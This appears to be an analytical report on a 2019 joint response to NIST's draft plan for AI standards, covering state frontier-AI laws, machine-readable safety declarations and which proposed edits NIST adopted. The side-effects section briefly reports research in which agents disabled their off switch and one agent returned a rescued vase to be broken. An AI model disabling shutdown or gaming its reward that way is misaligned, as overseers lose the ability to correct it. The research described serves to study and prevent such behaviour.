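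State laws now come closer to the risk tiers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company sets thresholds for catastrophic risk, possibly in several tiers, and how it reduces that risk. It must also cover risks from the company's internal use of its models, which can arise before customers have access. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days.

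New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026), the law will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation.

These are legal duties rather than consensus standards. A laboratory that adopts a consensus standard accepts requirements that others helped to write, whereas SB 53 requires a large developer to have a framework but lets it choose its own thresholds. Two companies can therefore both comply while tolerating different levels of risk. An agreed standard could narrow that difference, and it could enter the frameworks through SB 53's requirement that companies describe how they incorporate national and international standards. The laws also cover only the biggest developers, while the group's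 checklist was for researchers generally.

Legislators may not have used the 2019 proposal, despite the resemblance. They more likely drew on the frameworks that AI companies began to publish in 2023, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties stricter safeguards to more dangerous capabilities.

### Machine-readable declarations

The last proposed standard was a format in which developers, or an AI system itself, could state facts about the system for other software to read. The group gave the example of a mapping service that declares when sponsorship has influenced a recommended route, so that a phone could warn the driver automatically. The group thought such declarations could also help companies show compliance with later regulations. It described two kinds of declaration that concern safety.

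#### Side effects

The first would state which side effects the designers had considered and what they had done about them. Here the group relied on work led by Victoria Krakovna, a DeepMind researcher who, according to the podcast AXRP (2021), also co-founded the Future of Life Institute. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, gave the example of a robot that has to cross a room quickly, with a vase on the shortest path. If its reward depends only on speed, it will break the vase. Banning all irreversible actions isn't a good solution, because a robot under that rule couldn't break eggs to make an omelette. They subtracted a penalty from the reward instead:

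$$r(s_t,a_t)-\beta\,d(s_{t+1};s'_{t+1})$$

Here $r(s_t,a_t)$ is the reward for taking action $a_t$ in situation $s_t$, and $s_{t+1}$ is the resulting situation. The function $d$ measures how far $s_{t+1}$ differs from a baseline situation, $s'_{t+1}$, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty.

Suppose the robot earns 8 points for walking through the vase and 7 for going around it. If $\beta$ is 4 and breaking the vase counts as a difference of 0.5, the penalty is 2. Walking through the vase now earns only 6 points, so the robot goes around it. If an omelette is worth 20 points and breaking the eggs also adds a penalty of 2, the robot still makes the omelette.

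The choice of baseline matters a great deal. Krakovna and colleagues tested several baselines in small simulated worlds. When they compared the world with its starting state, an agent in a sushi restaurant took a dish off the conveyor belt to stop a customer from eating it, because eating it would be irreversible. When they compared the world with one in which the agent had never acted, an agent assigned to rescue a vase from a belt collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt to break. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that step avoided both problems.

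The penalty also depends on how the difference from the baseline is measured. If the measure only tests whether the agent can get back to the baseline, breaking one vase brings the same penalty as breaking a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues instead averaged, across all possible states, how much harder the agent had made each one to reach, so greater damage brought a greater penalty.

A declaration could include such choices, and some would matter to a buyer. In *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects*, a 2019 blog post that the joint response cites, Krakovna and colleagues reported that agents disabled their off switch when the penalty counted only losses of future options, but not when it also counted gains. However, penalising gains can discourage useful changes.

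All this worked in grid worlds simple enough for a computer to list every state. The researchers did not claim a complete solution and named more complex environments as an open problem. In a later paper, *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues rewarded agents for remaining able to do other tasks. They again had to deal with the incentive to interfere with other people's irreversible actions. An agent that browses the web or edits a company's software has far too many possible states to list, so its developer could declare which side effects it had considered but would struggle to quantify them this way.

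#### Compliance with safety standards

The second declaration would list the safety standards that a system meets. It is simpler, but it depends on honest reporting and on someone writing those standards first. The group didn't say who would check the declarations, and software can read a declaration in a standard format whether or not it is true.

In the August plan, NIST recommended tools for auditing AI systems, including records of how the systems were built and tested. It also listed an IEEE project on machine-readable privacy terms. It did not recommend a general format for safety declarations.

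Model cards, which came into use later, partly overlap with the standards proposed in the joint response. They are short documents that describe a model's intended uses, limits and test results. Researchers at Google had already proposed them by January 2019, so they don't derive from the response. Most model cards are prose for people to read, and companies include different information in them, which makes automatic comparison difficult.

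AI bills of materials are closer to the group's idea. They are machine-readable inventories of the models, datasets and software in a system, and grew out of similar inventories for ordinary software. SPDX 3.0, a format the Linux Foundation released in 2024, has fields for a safety risk assessment and for the standards a system complies with. The second field does almost exactly what the group wanted from a safety declaration. SPDX has no separate field for side effects, so a developer would have to describe them in the general entry on limitations.

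## The ten edits to NIST's draft and what the final plan adopted

NIST issued a comment form with its draft plan of 2 July 2019 and asked commenters to give a line number, a reason and the exact replacement text for each change. This format suited small corrections better than new ideas. The Center for the Governance of AI, Future of Life Institute and Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity (2019) filled in the form on 19 July and proposed ten changes, labelling the first five "major" and the rest "minor". They did not repeat their requests for a national testbed or any of their five standards.

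NIST adopted two of the ten as written, and half of another.

| No. | Draft plan, 2 July | July edit | August plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Two tables show where AI standards are available or in development | Add an appendix naming the standards and standards bodies behind each table cell | No appendix, but a few more examples in footnotes |
| 2 | System owners decide which risks to "accept, mitigate, or avoid" | Delete the sentence | Kept, with "and users" and "within existing regulations and policies" added |
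| 3 | It is unclear how standards should deal with ethics | Add that work on such standards is under way | Not added |
| 4 | The place of ethics in standards should depend on "the degree of risk to humans" | Say instead that ethics is especially important where AI affects people more directly | Kept, with a longer description of risk |
| 5 | Two points of consensus, on ethics and privacy | Add a third, on robust, secure and safe AI | Adopted as written |
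| 6 | Seven characteristics of trustworthy AI | Add "fairness and accountability" | "Accountability" added, "fairness" not |
| 7 | Three purposes of testing | Add "security" | Adopted as written |
| 8 | Auditing tools record events such as testing | Add "the broader consequences of using the AI system" | Not added, but faintly reflected in nearby text |
| 9 | Agencies buy "standard-based products and services" | Add "safe and trustworthy" | Not added |
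| 10 | Agencies keep a "flexible posture" on standards in regulation and procurement | Make it "principled, but flexible" | Not added |

### Safety over the life cycle and security in testing

NIST's draft named two areas where contributors to the plan seemed to agree: that the place of ethics in standards should depend on risk, and that any standard on handling personal information should cover privacy. The Future of Life Institute proposed a third, that standards should help to keep AI "robust, secure and safe" throughout a system's life cycle. NIST copied the institute's sentence into the August plan and changed "two areas" to "three areas".

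A system's life cycle runs from design to retirement. A program that reads X-rays might pass every test before release, then start making mistakes when the hospital buys a new scanner. A standard that covered the whole life cycle would also call for checks when the scanner changes.

The sentence added little new. NIST had already written in the draft that standards should address the need to monitor and manage AI systems throughout the product life cycle. The new sentence also appears among the points of "some consensus", not the recommendations to agencies. But those points had not covered safety before, and the new one, unlike the point on ethics, does not depend on how risky a system is.

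The other successful edit added one word, "security", to NIST's list of purposes for testing, which had been conformance, interoperability and comparison with human performance. NIST had already listed security as a characteristic of trustworthy AI and written that tests should assess trustworthiness, so the edit mostly made an implication explicit.

NIST did not adopt two larger requests about security. MITRE (2019), a non-profit that runs research centres for the government, wanted NIST's main table to include a separate row for security, marked as having no available standards. Booz Allen Hamilton (2019), a consulting firm, wanted NIST to work with industry on defences against attacks designed to fool AI systems.

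### Accountability without fairness

The group argued that fairness was central to trustworthy AI because algorithmic bias was so pervasive, and that the public would soon become disillusioned without accountability. These are NIST's lists of characteristics before and after the comments:

- **Draft plan:** accuracy, reliability, robustness, security, explainability, safety and privacy.
- **August plan:** accuracy, reliability, resiliency, objectivity, security, explainability, safety and accountability.

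NIST adopted the half about accountability in only one list. The August plan has three other lists of this kind, in the summary, the description of trustworthiness standards and the passage on metrics, and all three include objectivity but omit accountability. So NIST called accountability a characteristic of trustworthy AI but did not name it among the things that trustworthiness standards cover.

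MITRE also asked for fairness to be included on the same list, and IBM (2019) wanted descriptions of how people use AI to address it. Day, Ashlock, Bowmaster and two colleagues reviewed the draft for the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing. Ryan Day pointed out that the word "fairness" appeared in it only once.

NIST didn't define "objectivity" or explain why it preferred the term. It may have meant the word to cover bias. But a lender could apply one rule to every applicant without prejudice and still shut out most people from one neighbourhood, which many people would call objective but unfair. As a measurement agency, NIST may also have been wary of "fairness" because researchers had proposed several mathematical definitions of it, some of which generally can't hold at the same time.

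NIST removed privacy and robustness from the list but kept both in the plan. It expanded its point about privacy, adding that the risks vary with the use, the type of data and the cultural context. It also replaced "trustworthy AI" in many places with "reliable, robust, and trustworthy AI", the wording of the executive order. Robustness thus became a goal alongside trustworthiness, and "resiliency" replaced it on the list.

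NIST brought privacy back in 2021, in a draft report on users' trust in AI that listed it alongside the eight characteristics from August 2019. The Future of Life Institute's *NIST FLI Response to Trust and AI* (2021) asked NIST to define all nine. It noted that a table listed in the contents, which might have held the definitions, was missing from the draft.

Fairness was added a year later, when a 2022 draft of NIST's AI risk framework listed "fair and bias is managed" among the traits of trustworthy AI, according to the Insights Association's *NIST Proposes a Risk Management Approach for Artificial Intelligence* (2022). Too much had happened by then to credit the July edit for its inclusion.

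### Who decides which risks are acceptable

NIST ended the draft's discussion of ethics by writing that "ultimately, it is up to system owners" to decide which risks to accept. The Future of Life Institute wanted the sentence deleted. It objected that owners make such decisions in a larger legal, ethical and societal context and may not bear all the harm themselves. Carmakers, for example, can't simply decide how much danger from a self-driving car is acceptable, because they are subject to regulations and standards.

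Only this edit drew on the group's economic argument from June that companies neglect harm to other people. Two commenters raised related concerns in July. CSET (2019) warned that commercial pressure to release products quickly might lead industry to put less into safety standards, and noted that early private efforts such as the MLPerf benchmarks had focused on areas like training performance. A reviewer at the Department of Homeland Security wrote that AI providers might relax security, safety and privacy standards unless NIST ensured that such standards were available. NIST added neither warning to the plan.

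The same department's privacy office also objected to the sentence about system owners. DHS (2019) proposed replacing it with one that would make owners responsible for complying with the law and documenting their compliance.

NIST kept the sentence but wrote that "system owners and users" decide "within existing regulations and policies". It also changed the preceding discussion so that developers and policy makers consider risk "to individuals, communities, and society at large".

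There is a reasonable case for NIST's wording. Voluntary standards don't specify how much risk to take, so someone has to decide, and the organisation running a system usually knows most about how it will be used. Gwynne Kostin, one of the GSA reviewers, called the passage "an important caveat", especially in government, where the "safest" approach is to default to the most stringent one. If an agency held every AI tool to the standards for medical devices, it would buy very few of them.

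The new wording addresses the group's carmaker example but not its wider objection. Where no regulation exists, as was true of most AI research in 2019, the owner can still accept a risk that falls on others. Adding "users" doesn't help much. If a bank uses another company's software to assess loans, the bank and the software company both have a say in which risks are acceptable, but the loan applicant has none.

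### Ethics and the degree of risk

The group had a similar disagreement with NIST over ethics. In the draft, NIST wrote that how far standards include ethical considerations should be "tied tightly to the degree of risk to humans". The group feared that readers would conclude that some AI systems need little or no ethical thought. It wanted ethics to be part of every standards process from the start, and asked NIST to reword the sentence or, failing that, delete it.

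NIST made the sentence longer instead. Ethical considerations should now depend on the "type, likelihood, degree, and consequence of risk to humans".

NIST understandably wanted the amount of ethical analysis to be proportionate. Experts' time is limited, and a standard for software that predicts when a pump will fail doesn't need the same ethical analysis as one for software that advises judges on bail. Russ Vane, a reviewer at the Department of Homeland Security's cybersecurity agency, called it "excellent" that NIST had set out its points on ethics and privacy, and thought no one should disagree with them.

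People often discover a risk only by asking ethical questions, and they might not ask them once a committee has classed a tool as low-risk. For example, a hospital scheduling tool looks harmless until somebody asks whether it gives worse appointments to patients who missed earlier ones because they lacked transport.

The two versions are similar in practice. The group's replacement also gave more weight to some applications than others, so it was really asking for a minimum that applies everywhere. NIST partly provided one in its list of desirable characteristics, which includes sensitivity to ethical considerations regardless of risk. The longer description of risk might also help with the group's long-term concerns, because it lists "consequence" separately from "likelihood", so a very unlikely disaster could still justify attention.

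### The edits that left little trace

NIST's tables had one column for "available" standards and another for those "being developed", but NIST filled the cells with marks and named few of the standards. The Future of Life Institute wanted an appendix listing the standards for each cell and the bodies responsible for them, so that agencies and companies could plan where to take part.

Others also found the tables hard to use. Clouse (2019) thought a star under "available" could mislead readers into thinking no further work was needed. MITRE suggested columns showing whether the existing standards were adequate. NIST added notes explaining the columns and named a few more examples, such as ISO/IEC 27005 for managing information security risks. It left the long list of standards in its appendix arranged by organisation, so an agency interested in safety still had to search the whole list.

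The kind of appendix the group wanted would have taken work to compile and maintain. NIST pointed out that its areas overlap, so one standard might belong in several cells, and that any such list is current only at the time it is compiled.

The group also asked for a sentence saying that work on ethics, governance and privacy standards was under way, because it worried that readers would otherwise think nobody was dealing with these problems. The second table already showed this work, but NIST did not add the sentence. In the new summary, NIST repeated its doubts about the scientific basis for ethics standards and added a suggestion from Microsoft (2019) that specialists trained in law and ethics should consider such matters. Microsoft argued that engineers writing technical standards would find it hard to do so.

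The edit on "broader consequences" concerned tools for auditing AI. The group wanted audits to show, for instance, whether a system disproportionately affected particular communities. NIST rewrote the passage without the phrase, but said that the tools could help document gaps between predicted and actual outcomes, and that some could focus on the risks and impacts in a particular sector. In a separate passage, on documenting how people use AI, NIST asked for the practical implications "for persons who may be affected". That is closer to the group's concern, but the Department of Homeland Security may have prompted the change, since it had asked for an assessment of "the risk to individuals" in the same passage.

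NIST adopted neither edit about procurement and regulation. In the list of ways agencies fulfil their missions, it corrected "standard-based products" to "standards-based products" but did not add "safe and trustworthy". It also rewrote its advice on a flexible posture as "be flexible", without including "principled". The group had wanted that word to tie procurement and regulation to American values and to the AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD).

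Industry argued for the opposite approach. Microsoft warned that buying products based on standards might be difficult in such a young market because many of the standards didn't exist yet. The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade association, cautioned in its *Response to Draft "Plan for Federal Engagement in Developing Technical Standards"* (2019) that procurement officers too often cite standards they don't understand. Both objections are reasons to leave agencies plenty of discretion, though neither rules out the words "safe" or "principled".

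### How far the group influenced the text

A match between an edit and the final plan doesn't prove that the edit caused the change. The life-cycle sentence closely follows the OECD's summary of its AI principles, which the United States had endorsed in May. The group said that several responses to the RFI contained similar language.

The timing still suggests that the group may have influenced the change. According to NIST's list, the last RFI response arrived on 17 June, so NIST had all the responses, as well as the OECD principles, before it issued a draft without the sentence. The sentence appeared only after the July comments.

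Twelve other July comments contain neither this request nor the one about security testing. They came from Clouse, CSET, MITRE, GSA, Microsoft, IBM, ITI, Booz Allen Hamilton, the Department of Homeland Security, Ponikvar (2019) at another of the department's offices, Ferguson (2019) at Kaiser Permanente and Israelsen (2019) at United Technologies Research Center. NIST's *Public Comments* (2019) lists 43 submissions, so somebody else may have made the same requests. But the group's filing is the most likely source of the life-cycle sentence, because the wording is identical. It is less clearly the source of "security", a single word that an editor could easily have added unprompted.

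NIST often copied commenters' wording. Ponikvar proposed that agencies "identify the appropriate level of engagement", and NIST inserted the step word for word. Bright (2019), of the Food and Drug Administration, suggested a career path for staff who work on standards, and the August plan contains nearly the same sentence. A phrase about uniform "vocabulary and nomenclature" came from GSA. This makes it more plausible that NIST took the life-cycle sentence from the group, but it also suggests that the group had no special access, because ready-made text that committed NIST to little had a good chance of being adopted whoever sent it.

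The other changes are harder to attribute to the group. The word "accountability" could have come from several places, since IBM had asked for an AI "accountability framework" and the draft already had a passage on accountability tools. The phrase "within existing regulations and policies" fits the privacy office's demand for legal compliance at least as well as it fits the group's carmaker example.

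An appendix to the August plan lists committees of ISO and of its joint committee with IEC whose work touches on AI. The list is almost identical to one in the June joint response, but it was already in NIST's draft, so it did not come from the July edits. NIST credited the material in that appendix to RFI respondents and federal agencies in general, without naming a source for this list.

The joint response is only one possible source of the list. The AI committee of INCITS, the body that organises US participation in the joint ISO and IEC work, had filed on 29 May, according to NIST. The American National Standards Institute, which represents the United States at ISO, filed on 6 June, the same day as the group. Either would have had such a list. It includes committees on office equipment and identity cards, which AI policy researchers would be unlikely to choose on their own, so the group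 and NIST may both have copied it from a standards organisation.
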